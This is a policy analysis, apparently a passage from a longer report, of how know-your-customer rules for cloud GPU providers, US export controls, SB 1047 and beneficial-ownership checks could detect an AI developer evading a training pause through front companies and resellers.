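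ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China to identify their end users. The rule's own summary is less definite. It calls for "robust due diligence" by data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters, who must check whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies.

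This is a duty to investigate in support of a licence requirement. The summary mentions no list of identity details like the one in the 2024 proposed rule, and no annual certification that a provider has checked every account. A data centre operator still has to learn who its large customers are and who they work for, since it can't otherwise tell whether it needs a licence, but it has more freedom to decide how to investigate and when to stop. If it mistakenly concludes that a customer has no connection to China, it has no reason to apply for a licence, and Commerce may never hear of the customer.

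When a company applies, Commerce learns about the arrangement before the computing power may lawfully change hands, and officials review the application case by case. This process is stronger than the training report in the 2024 proposed rule, which would have informed Commerce without requiring the provider to wait for an answer.

#### Existing customers and recommendation systems

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to companies in the listed group have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so Commerce would have about four weeks to act on objections before the licence deadline.

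A data centre that keeps serving these customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chip shipments, which matter to any provider that wants to replace ageing hardware. The threat may also reflect a weakness in the government's legal position, because a data centre that continues an old contract might argue that it has not exported or transferred anything. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users as significant but contestable.

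Commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers or posts to social media users, are exempt. Commerce considers them a lesser threat to national security than advanced AI models. A Chinese retailer can therefore still rent thousands of GPUs in Malaysia for its recommender system. But the exemption makes the rule harder to apply, because companies also train recommender systems on GPUs, and a firm such as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, both runs them and develops large language models. A provider relying on the exemption must be able to tell which of the two its customer is working on. A pause that let developers keep serving their existing models would create the same difficulty.

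#### The five-country licence and American companies

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. This requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

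Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, can receive chips in these five countries without that licence, but the supplier has to report the transactions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the reports are monthly. The exclusion doesn't apply to section 744.24. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence, but it still needs a licence if it knows the site will supply more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

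The monthly reports could be of some use in a pause. They would give Commerce a running record of advanced chips reaching American companies in five countries, including any that a lab used to quietly build its own cluster in Johor. If the lab instead rented chips there from an American cloud company, the shipment report would list the cloud company as the recipient and might not show who later used the chips.

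#### What the rule would do to a paused developer

Section 744.24 does not stop an American lab from renting chips abroad through an American or Singaporean front company, as long as no company headquartered in a listed country uses the chips or benefits from them. If the data centre discovered the lab through due diligence, it could record that the real client was American and continue the service. It would not have to tell anyone, even though a pause is meant to prevent this arrangement.

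American data centres seem even further outside the rule, which covers exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them. A cloud company that buys chips in the United States and installs them in Virginia does none of these things. The 2024 proposed rule would have covered that data centre's foreign customers, so the two rules complement each other more than the second replaces the first.

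Another change in the November rule slightly helps a developer that wants to continue training elsewhere, which would require copying its model's weights to the rented servers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put some model weights under export control and, in some cases, required a licence to send them abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule deletes the classification on which this control depended. Commerce had never enforced the control, so the developer is no freer in practice, but the deletion removes a possible record of weights leaving the country.

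The rule would be more useful in a pause that included China. If a Chinese developer agreed to stop and then rented a large cluster in Thailand through another company, a data centre that knew about this would need a licence, which the US could refuse. Officials would formally have to base the decision on American national security and foreign policy, but they could treat a broken pause as a threat to both.

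Commerce could also, in principle, use the same method against American developers that use data centres abroad. A new end-use control might require a licence for chips in a foreign data centre that trains models for a developer under a binding pause. This would reach foreign-owned cloud companies that an ordinary American KYC law could not. It would not cover data centres on American soil, so Congress or the states would have to provide other powers for those.

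#### Reactions and pressure on other countries

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called the rule an important step that would close loopholes China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Lawyers at Morrison Foerster were more cautious. They questioned the rule's treatment of past rentals and advised data centre operators to review their customer checks, contracts and exposure to enforcement, and to consider raising concerns with the agency.

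The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that they had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The rule came out during a dispute within the administration over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip diversion. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company.

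For data centres, enforcement matters more than which department drafted the text. The bureau has to process licence applications and investigate companies that fail to apply, in countries where it depends on local cooperation. Commerce has therefore threatened governments as well as firms. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. It may also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which bars them from receiving controlled American goods without a licence. A pause would need similar pressure on any country willing to host a hidden training run.

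### Remote-access bills in Congress

Congress has been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in 2025. The bill would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology much as it controls physical shipments. Lawler argued that existing controls did not apply to remote access, so China could use American technology through the cloud. As of mid-November 2026, the House had passed the bill, but it was not yet law.

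The November rule achieves part of the bill's purpose through controls on the chips themselves. A statute would still give Commerce firmer authority, particularly if a provider had bought its chips years earlier and argued that renting them out involved no transfer. It would also be harder for a later administration to undo. But the bill leaves the details to regulation, so it would not by itself specify what providers must ask their customers or what records they must keep. Because it concerns access by foreigners, it would not help against a domestic front company working for a domestic lab.

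ABC News describes several other proposals before the Senate. One would let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, another would have Commerce track chips to prevent diversion, and a third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Tracking could help locate chips but would not identify who was renting them.

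### Schemes aimed at AI risk

#### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim proposed their scheme in October 2023, the same month as Order 14110. They wanted to close loopholes in export controls and to give the government early warning of sudden or dangerous advances in AI. The second aim applies to American developers as much as foreign ones, so their scheme depends on how much computing power a customer uses.

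They called for a "dynamic" threshold, which the government would revise with industry's help. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips get cheaper, because more ordinary customers cross it, and as training methods improve, because developers can build a dangerous model without reaching it. The second problem is more serious for a pause, because a lab with a strong model and good researchers may gain a lot from a training run that is small by frontier standards.

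The scheme's questions about purpose and onward rental would be harder for a front company to handle than the 2024 proposed rule would have been. The company would have to disclose the lab or lie, and investigators could use the record of a lie if the run were later discovered.

However, the government would not automatically receive the disclosure, because providers would report only high-risk customers and a well-known American lab would not match the profile Egan and Heim sketched. The government would have to add paused developers, and companies renting for them, to that profile. This would be a small change, since the identity checks, records and reporting channel would already exist.

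Egan and Heim also saw an advantage in regulating rentals rather than chip sales. A government can't easily take back chips once they're sold, but a provider can reduce or suspend a rental. Officials could therefore intervene against one training run without depriving the customer of computing power for everything else. They acknowledged that the US would need to get other countries to cooperate for the scheme to remain effective, and that the government would need staff able to administer it.

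Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a similar idea in April 2024. Their framework would have required companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI to vet their customers, especially foreign ones, and to report large purchases or usage to an oversight body. Congress did not enact it.

#### California's SB 1047

California came closer when its legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024. Most of the public argument was about AI developers' duties, but the bill also contained a section on companies that operate computing clusters. That section was not limited to foreign customers.

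The bill defined a computing cluster as machines connected by a data centre network of more than 100 gigabits per second, usable for training AI, with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. An operator's duties would begin when a customer used enough computing resources to train a "covered model". Initially, that meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by further training a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million.

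SB 1047's provision on further training addressed a question that the 2024 proposed rule left open. Under the bill, a developer could not add substantial training to a covered model and count the result as a small new project. The 90-day run on 10,000 chips in the earlier example, at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would be just large enough to count as substantial.

But the bill's definition of a cluster could have left the same run uncovered. Those 10,000 chips have a combined peak of about 10¹⁹ operations per second, a tenth of the bill's minimum, so their operator would have had duties only if the chips were part of a much larger network. In 2024, clusters that met the minimum were rare and mostly belonged to the biggest companies. Many smaller GPU clouds would therefore have been exempt, even if they rented all their chips to one customer.

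An operator within the bill would have had to write and follow procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat the assessment and validate the customer's information before each further use on that scale;
- retain the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the service, with dates and times;
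- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

The assessment of intent is the requirement most relevant to a pause. The 2024 proposed rule left providers to report training they happened to know about, whereas SB 1047 would have made an operator assess, before the customer started, whether the customer intended to train a large model. The shutdown requirement meant that somebody could act on that assessment. But the list did not include beneficial owners or whether the customer was acting for someone else. An operator could have followed every step and still recorded a front company as its customer, with the company's truthful statement that it intended to train a large model.

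Anyone who trained a covered model would have counted as its developer and would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol before training began, publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general. A little-known software company that did this would have attracted immediate attention. If it had instead told the operator that it had no plan to train such a model, it would have avoided that attention but left a false answer in the operator's files.

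Operators had to report only if the attorney general asked. They had to keep records for seven years, compared with two under the 2024 proposed rule, but without routine reporting those records were better suited to tracing a run afterwards than to detecting it in progress. Penalties on operators were small for the industry, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Enforcement against a cluster in Texas or Norway might also have led to disputes over the reach of a state law.

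Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He did not single out the cluster duties. A year later, Newsom signed California's next attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require cloud companies to identify customers.

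### The schemes compared

None of the schemes has all three features that a pause on American developers would need: SB 1047's coverage of domestic customers, Egan and Heim's questions about hidden clients, and the remote-access rule's coverage of foreign data centres.

| Scheme and status | Whom it covers | Trigger | What the provider must find out | Who is told | Does it cover a paused US developer? |
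|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule (shelved) | Foreign customers of US providers and their foreign resellers | Any account; large training runs for reports | Identity, beneficial owners, payment, access records | Commerce, through annual certifications and training reports | Not if it rents through a US company with US owners |
| May 2025 guidance (no new duties) | Sellers of chips to foreign cloud providers | Knowledge of certain weapons or military-intelligence uses; warning signs | Nothing directly; sellers examine the provider | Commerce, if the seller needs a licence | No |
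| January 2026 chip rule (in force) | Exporters of certain chips to China | Licence application | Remote users, for the application | Commerce | No |
| 2026 remote-access rule (in force) | Exporters and data centres serving companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries | More than 12 million aggregate TPP, with knowledge | Customers' headquarters, ownership and hidden clients, through due diligence | Commerce, if a licence is needed | No, unless a company from a listed country is involved |
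| Remote Access Security Act (passed the House) | Foreigners with remote access to controlled technology | Left to Commerce | Left to Commerce | Left to Commerce | Not if it rents through a US company |
| Egan and Heim's scheme (proposal) | All customers renting at frontier scale | A threshold that the government updates | Identity, beneficial owners, purpose, onward rental | The government, for high-risk customers | Yes, but reported only if the risk profile includes it |
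| SB 1047 (vetoed) | All customers of very large clusters | Enough computing power to train a covered model | Identity, purpose, payment, intent to train | California's attorney general, on request | Yes, but a front company could appear as the customer |

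## Finding the real owner behind a customer company

An ownership check can reveal who holds shares in a company that rents GPUs. But a paused developer could use such a company without holding any shares in it, so even a perfect check might not expose the arrangement. Real checks also fail in simpler ways. In field experiments, many banks and company-formation firms either did not ask who owned the company or accepted the wrong person's passport.

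### From the registry to a person

A provider would normally start with the company registry in the place where the customer was formed. An entry confirms that the company exists and usually gives its address and directors. It may also name the legal owner, but that can be another company or a nominee, someone paid to lend their name to a role. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe most registries as passive archives and knew of only one, in Jersey, that held the names of beneficial owners.

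Britain and the European Union later promoted public registries of beneficial owners. However, owners had to declare themselves but did not have to prove anything, according to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). The British registry at the time included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

The provider would therefore ask the customer for documents such as its certificate of incorporation, by-laws, a list of shareholders and a chart showing who owns those shareholders. It would also collect passports from the people at the top of the chart. A passport helps establish who someone is, but not whether they own the company. For that, the provider needs shareholder agreements, trust deeds or bank records that show who paid for the shares and who receives the profits.

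Once the provider has the chart, it can apply the 25 percent test. A common method is to multiply the stakes along each chain. For example, someone who owns half of a holding company that owns half of the customer has an indirect stake of 25 percent, which just meets the threshold.

The "substantial control" test is meant for people who have power without a large stake, such as a chief executive or an investor who can choose the board. The provider has to read contracts and ask who makes the important decisions, rather than calculate a percentage. The answer may depend on agreements the provider hasn't seen.

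Finally, the provider compares all these names with government lists. Treasury sanctions generally forbid Americans to do business with a listed party, which includes renting it servers. The Entity List restricts exports, which have not generally included rentals, so a match there does not by itself rule out renting to the company. Treasury sanctions also cover any company that listed parties together own at least half of, so the provider can't finish screening until it knows the owners.

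### A worked example

Suppose that Larkmere, an invented software company, wants to rent 10,000 GPUs. It has three shareholders:

- The founder holds 30 percent.
- A holding company has 50 percent. A private investor owns half of the holding company, and a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List owns the other half.
- An investment fund has 20 percent. All of the fund's money came from a paused developer.

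The founder has also privately agreed to hold the 30 percent on behalf of the developer's finance chief. The developer and its finance chief are therefore behind half of Larkmere, although neither appears in the registry.

| Check | What the provider learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Larkmere exists and has named directors, and perhaps named shareholders | Who is behind the holding company and the fund |
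| Identity documents | The founder and the investor are real people | The founder's private agreement |
| 25 percent test | The founder has 30 percent and the investor 25 percent | The developer's 20 percent through the fund, and the finance chief's hidden 30 percent |
| Substantial control | Who runs Larkmere, and any special powers the fund has | Powers set out in agreements the provider has not seen |
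| List screening | The chipmaker is a part-owner, if the provider screens the holding company's owners | The developer, which is not on a list |

The chipmaker's indirect stake is also 25 percent, but the test in the 2024 proposed rule counts only individuals. The provider would have to trace ownership further up the chain, and if thousands of people owned shares in the chipmaker, the provider might find nobody to name.

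A 10 percent threshold would reveal the fund's stake and give the provider a reason to ask where the fund's money came from. It would also produce many more names to check at ordinary companies. It would not reveal the founder's private agreement, since the founder already appears to own 30 percent.

### When the developer owns nothing

Now suppose the founder does own all of Larkmere. The paused developer pays Larkmere to rent the GPUs, and the developer's own engineers train on them. Every ownership document is accurate, and a provider that names the founder as the beneficial owner is right.

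A law could define substantial control to include a client that decides how a company uses its main asset. But many honest small firms depend on one large client, and a broad definition would count that client as their owner. It seems simpler to ask the customer who the computing power is for, as Egan and Heim proposed. The provider could then look for evidence that contradicts the answer.

A good place to start is how the customer pays. Renting 10,000 GPUs for 90 days comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $65 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. A company with annual revenue of $8 million would need another source of money. The provider sees only Larkmere's payment, but Larkmere's bank can also see the earlier transfer from the developer. The provider would have to ask for accounts or client contracts, while an investigator with legal powers could go to the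 bank. The money may have an innocent source, since start-ups often spend investors' money long before they have much revenue.

Staff are another clue to who is behind a customer. Large training runs need specialised engineers, and some of them will probably have to contact the provider about network faults or broken machines. If Larkmere has ten employees and everyone filing its support requests works for the developer, that is better evidence of who is behind Larkmere than any share register. Recent staff moves between the two companies are weaker evidence because AI engineers change jobs often.

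The provider can also examine who administers the account and can add users, which organisation's login system they use, and where they connect from. These records are closely tied to the training itself because the people running it need access to the machines. But consultants routinely manage cloud accounts for clients.

Any one of these clues might be innocent, but all three together would be much harder to explain if the company had told the provider it was working only for itself. Even then, the government might not learn of them unless the law required the provider to report them.

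### Asking for anonymous companies

The best evidence on whether businesses carry out identity checks comes from experiments by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. International rules call for firms that set up companies to identify those companies' real owners. To test whether firms do so, the researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries. In each email, they asked the firm to set up a company, stressed confidentiality and asked what identity documents it needed.

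Findley and colleagues found that firms did not ask for proper identification in 48 percent of their replies, and did not ask for any identification in 22 percent. In a separate American sample, only about ten of the 1,722 firms asked for a certified identity document, which is the international standard.

The researchers randomly varied what the emails said. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption. Other customers claimed to work in government procurement in a highly corrupt country, or to work for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia and be citizens of a country associated with terrorism. Some customers offered to pay extra for confidentiality, and others mentioned the rules or possible penalties. The table gives results as a share of all emails sent, including those that got no reply.

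| Type of email | No identification required, international sample | Certified identification required, international sample | No identification required, US sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 5.7% |
| Offer to pay extra | 6.0% | 14.2% | Not tested |
| Mention of international rules | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.8% |
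| Mention of international penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | Not tested |
| Mention of the US tax authority | Not tested | Not tested | 7.6% |

A suspected link to terrorism made firms less willing to offer an anonymous company. An offer to pay extra made them less likely to ask for certified documents, and so did a corruption risk, which should have prompted more scrutiny. Reminding firms of the international rules made no significant difference, which suggests that ignorance of them was not the main problem. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service reduced offers of anonymous companies by about a third.

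About half of the international emails and 77 percent of the American ones went unanswered. Most of the firms that didn't reply probably never answer such emails, rather than using silence to turn away suspicious customers. When the researchers sent them a harmless question under another name, more than 90 percent ignored that too.

Firms in tax havens were better at checking identification than firms in rich countries. On average, a customer had to approach about 25 firms in a tax haven before one offered a company without identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and eight in rich ones. In some countries that regulated these firms, compliance was nearly perfect. Findley, Nielson and Sharman concluded in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that compliance was highest where governments regulated and audited the firms.

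The wording of the law seems to matter much less. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behavior of 1,639 firms in 176 countries with official ratings of those countries' laws. Ratings for the rule on beneficial ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation between firms, and ratings for two related rules explained almost none. A government could therefore pass a KYC law for cloud companies, receive a good rating for it and still have little idea whether providers were checking their customers.

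The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of reforms. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, while the share that received a response meeting the full standard fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Findley and colleagues were cautious about calling this a decline, because the two rounds used different pools of firms, but they found no sign of improvement.

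### Asking banks for accounts

Banks are a closer model for cloud companies than the firms that set up shell companies, because banks keep serving a customer after the first check. They also face much tighter regulation. For their next experiment, the three researchers legally formed a dozen companies and sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks asking for a corporate account.

ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes shell companies whose locations signalled different risks. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh corruption, and Pakistan terrorist financing. Companies in Australia and New Zealand served as the baseline. The researchers also varied the companies' stated business from $500,000 to $30 million, and in some emails they insisted on keeping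 the owner secret.

An early draft of *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports that banks answered 22.7 percent of the emails. A link to Pakistan or a demand for secrecy led banks to refuse more often, but not to ask for better proof of ownership. They seemed to simply accept or reject customers, although regulators expect them to examine risky customers more closely. The amount of money on offer made no significant difference.

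The researchers asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to react much more strongly to risk than they did. In a summary of the published study, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest that banks follow routines, so staff send roughly the same answer to very different customers.

About a third of the banks' replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that these had to belong to the company's actual owner. A passport from the person who sent the email would apparently have been enough. This is the finding most directly relevant to front companies. Establishing who really owns a company is much harder to reduce to a box on a form than obtaining a passport.

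The experiment is a limited guide to cloud providers. It recorded what banks said they would require when a stranger emailed them, and some might have asked for more before opening an account. A provider negotiating the contract for a reserved cluster would have more opportunity to ask questions. But banks had trained compliance staff, decades of practice and the threat of multibillion-dollar fines, while most cloud companies would start with less.

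Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could examine their few very large customers in depth, but the banks did not become more careful when a customer brought sixty times as much business. A cloud rule would therefore probably have to specify the extra checks and have someone test whether providers carry them out. Regulators could do this much as the researchers did, by forming real companies with different warning signs and asking GPU providers for a cluster.

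### What US records can show

Congress tried to improve American ownership data with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. The act required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so an American software company that rents GPUs for an American lab no longer has to file a report. Sanneh (2026) wrote in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the administration had thereby "eliminated most U.S. beneficial ownership reporting".

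The change matters less to cloud providers than to investigators. The Act never opened the database to the public or included cloud providers among the businesses that could consult it. It also exempted companies with more than 20 full-time American employees, over $5 million in US revenue and an American office, which might have covered a front company with a real business, though not a shell company. Still, investigators lost a central place to look up small companies and must now rely more on state registries, banks and the companies themselves.

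Banks still collect ownership information under FinCEN's 2016 Customer Due Diligence Rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026. Banks would not have to collect the same ownership details each time an existing corporate customer opened another account, an exemption FinCEN had already granted. They could ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risks justified it. They would no longer be allowed to accept an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number when identifying an owner. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

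The FDIC (2026), which supervises many American banks, welcomed the proposal as a way for banks to concentrate on the greatest threats. WilmerHale also sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. Skipping repeat checks is reasonable when a business opens a second current account, but it would be a poor model for computing, where a customer might rent eight GPUs one year and 8,000 the next. The repeat checks in California's SB 1047 would suit such a customer better.

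Neither the existing bank rule nor the proposed changes would require a bank to tell a cloud provider that a customer's money comes from a paused developer. But the bank may be the only company that can see both the developer's payment to Larkmere and Larkmere's payment to the provider, so an investigator would want the bank's records early.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

Export controls use a higher ownership threshold but add together the stakes of listed owners. In September 2025, Commerce extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) restates the test as covering any company in which one or more listed companies own at least 50 percent in total, directly or indirectly. Companies restricted only because of their owners count as listed companies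 when applying the test.

In Larkmere's case, the Chinese chipmaker owns half of the holding company, so the holding company is restricted. The holding company owns half of Larkmere, so Larkmere is restricted too, even though the chipmaker's indirect stake is only 25 percent. If the chipmaker owned 49 percent of the holding company and no other listed party owned a share, neither company would be restricted.

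Commerce modelled the test on the Treasury's sanctions rule, according to Thompson Hine's *White House announces one year suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The Affiliates Rule was in effect for about six weeks before Commerce suspended it on 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of an agreement with China but applied to companies from every country. The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept it suspended until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce between the two countries.

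Businesses had complained about the work involved. Thea Kendler, a former senior Commerce official, warned in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* that companies would face much more due diligence even if they had no dealings with China. She said the rule's effectiveness would depend partly on whether companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, could handle the extra work. Commerce estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean only 245 fewer licence applications, so most of the burden would fall on companies checking customers who turned out not to need a licence.

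Some companies apply a similar test voluntarily. Axios reports that Anthropic decided in 2025 to cut ties with companies more than 50 percent owned by a Chinese parent. A joint venture half owned by a Chinese company would pass that test but could fail Commerce's if the Chinese partner were on the Entity List.

A pause law could borrow the affiliates rule by listing paused developers and automatically including any company they own at least half of. That would stop a developer from training through a subsidiary with a different name. It would not affect Larkmere in the version where the founder owns everything.

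### Why a weak check can still deter

The bank experiment offers some evidence that identity rules make deception harder. In the earlier study, the researchers could send emails from invented consultants. Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so Findley and colleagues formed real companies, used their real names and gave accurate information about their business, though they did not mention the study. One of the companies, in Pakistan, was still not fully registered after two years.

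A paused developer can afford lawyers and company fees, but secrecy is harder to maintain because each additional company needs people to sign its documents and answer the provider's questions. Those people may later talk to investigators, especially if they face punishment themselves.

The checks also create records that investigators can use later. *Global Shell Games* describes a formation firm that said it took no information from customers and so had none to give. If Larkmere had stated in writing that it was renting GPUs for its own products, and the access records showed the developer's engineers using them, investigators could pursue the contradiction.

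Whether the false statement was also a crime would depend on the law. The 2024 proposed rule would have prohibited deceiving Commerce through another person. A KYC rule for a pause would need to cover lies told to the provider as well, since most customers would never deal with the government directly. Prosecutors might then find it easier to prove that Larkmere lied about its client than to prove that a particular training run broke the pause.

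Deterrence would still be weak if a customer could keep trying until one provider failed to check. Suppose 20 providers could supply a large enough cluster and each had an independent 10 percent chance of missing the problem. The chance that at least one would miss it is about 88 percent. A duty to report refused applications would make repeated attempts riskier for the developer, because the first provider to turn Larkmere away could alert the government before Larkmere reached the others.

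## Resellers and smaller GPU clouds

If Larkmere rents GPUs from a reseller, the company that runs the machines may never have heard of Larkmere. The evidence that could expose the paused developer is then spread across several companies, some of which have good commercial reasons to keep their share of it private.

### A chain of three companies

Corran Cloud and Tessel are also invented companies. Corran Cloud owns 10,000 GPUs and keeps them in a building it leases from a former bitcoin miner. It rents all of them as bare metal to Tessel, a reseller. Tessel rents them to Larkmere for 90 days, and Larkmere lets the paused developer's engineers train on them.

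| Party | Whom it deals with | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Corran | The building's power use and cooling |
| Corran, chip owner and cloud provider | The landlord and Tessel | Number of chips and hours, power use, network traffic, hardware faults |
| Tessel, reseller | Corran and Larkmere | Larkmere's identity documents, payments and support requests |
| Larkmere, front company | Tessel and the developer | The contract with the developer, and whatever the engineers choose to share |
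| Paused developer | Larkmere | Everything about the training |

Identity information stops moving up this chain at two points. Larkmere hides the developer from Tessel. Tessel doesn't tell Corran about Larkmere either, but its aim is to protect its business, since Corran could offer Larkmere the same GPUs directly at a lower price. In its comments on the 2024 proposed rule, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, called customer information a closely guarded asset of resellers. It added that the infrastructure's owner may have no reason to collect a user's payment or contact details.

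The extra company also splits up clues that would be much more revealing together. Tessel can see that a company with $8 million in revenue is spending $65 million on GPUs, but may not know what the company is using them for. Corran can see signs of a very large training run, but these are unremarkable if it assumes Tessel has a large, well-known client.

Chains like this are common. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), tested who owned the internet addresses of rented machines. In numerous tests of smaller providers, the address traced back to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. The review also found that on Brev, an Nvidia website for renting GPUs, machines from one provider, DataCrunch, seemed to come through the software of another company, Shadeform.

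Sometimes the reseller is the larger company. Microsoft rents computing power from smaller GPU clouds and resells it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns AI chips. One supplier, the bitcoin miner IREN, agreed to provide Microsoft with 200 megawatts of GPUs in Childress, Texas. IREN may know nothing about Microsoft's customers, but Microsoft is probably better equipped than IREN to check them.

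### Reselling, bare metal, colocation and marketplaces

A reseller may rent out virtual machines or bare-metal servers, with or without its own software. Customers can also lease bare metal directly from the owner, which frontier labs prefer for security reasons. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that these labs generally limit the cloud operator to read-only access to its own systems. Because its most reputable customers ask for privacy, a provider can't treat such a request as a warning sign.

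Colocation means renting space, power and cooling for chips that the tenant supplies. The landlord can measure the tenant's electricity use but has no accounts or logins to inspect. Nanos and his co-authors note in the 2025 review that some tenants can lock the landlord out of the facility.

An online marketplace pools GPUs from many owners and lets users rent them through one website. Some marketplaces sign the rental contract themselves, while others only connect users with owners. As a result, the marketplace, the GPU owner or a payment company may hold the information that identifies the user.

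The US rules treat these arrangements differently. The table's entries for the 2026 remote-access rule are for cases where a company from a listed country gets more than 12 million TPP of computing power and the exporter or data centre knows this.

| Arrangement | 2024 proposed rule (shelved) | 2026 remote-access rule (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Reselling | US resellers check foreign customers; US providers make foreign resellers do so | Covers access through a reseller |
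| Bare-metal lease | Treated like any other IaaS | Covered |
| Colocation | Landlord apparently outside; chip owner covered if it rents the chips out | Covers chips in the building, but the landlord's own duty is less clear |
| Marketplace | Covered if the marketplace sells IaaS itself; unclear if it only makes introductions | Depends on the capacity of each data centre or group of linked ones |

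The 2026 remote-access rule would add together GPUs at different sites only if they were linked, so a marketplace could offer 100 H100s at each of 100 sites without any site coming near the threshold. This gap is more serious for smaller experiments than for large training runs, which need chips on one fast network.

Colocation is the bigger problem for a pause. If Larkmere bought its own chips and put them in a rented hall, it would not be renting computing power, so a KYC rule for cloud companies would not apply. Egan and Heim allowed for this, suggesting that a domestic version of their scheme could also cover companies that sell hardware and companies whose in-house computing power exceeds the threshold.

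The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to exclude from the definition of "reseller" companies that rent servers to build their own products, such as web applications. That is sensible for a photo-editing service, but a company that rents 10,000 GPUs and trains a model to a client's specifications could also claim to be selling a finished service. A rule for a pause would therefore need to cover training on someone else's behalf.

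### How large the smaller clouds are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Smaller GPU clouds owned only part of the remaining 29 percent, which also includes the chips of Chinese companies, research laboratories and developers such as xAI. The consultancy Gartner expects smaller clouds to take 20 percent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, according to *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (Gibson, 2026).

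Estimates of the number of providers vary widely. SemiAnalysis tracked 209 GPU clouds of all sizes in November 2025. *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), a report from the commercial directory viabandwidth, counted 588 companies offering GPUs in July 2026. It classed 375 as running their own infrastructure, 76 as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, and left the other 105 unclassified. The directory includes general web hosts that offer a few GPUs, which probably explains much of the difference.

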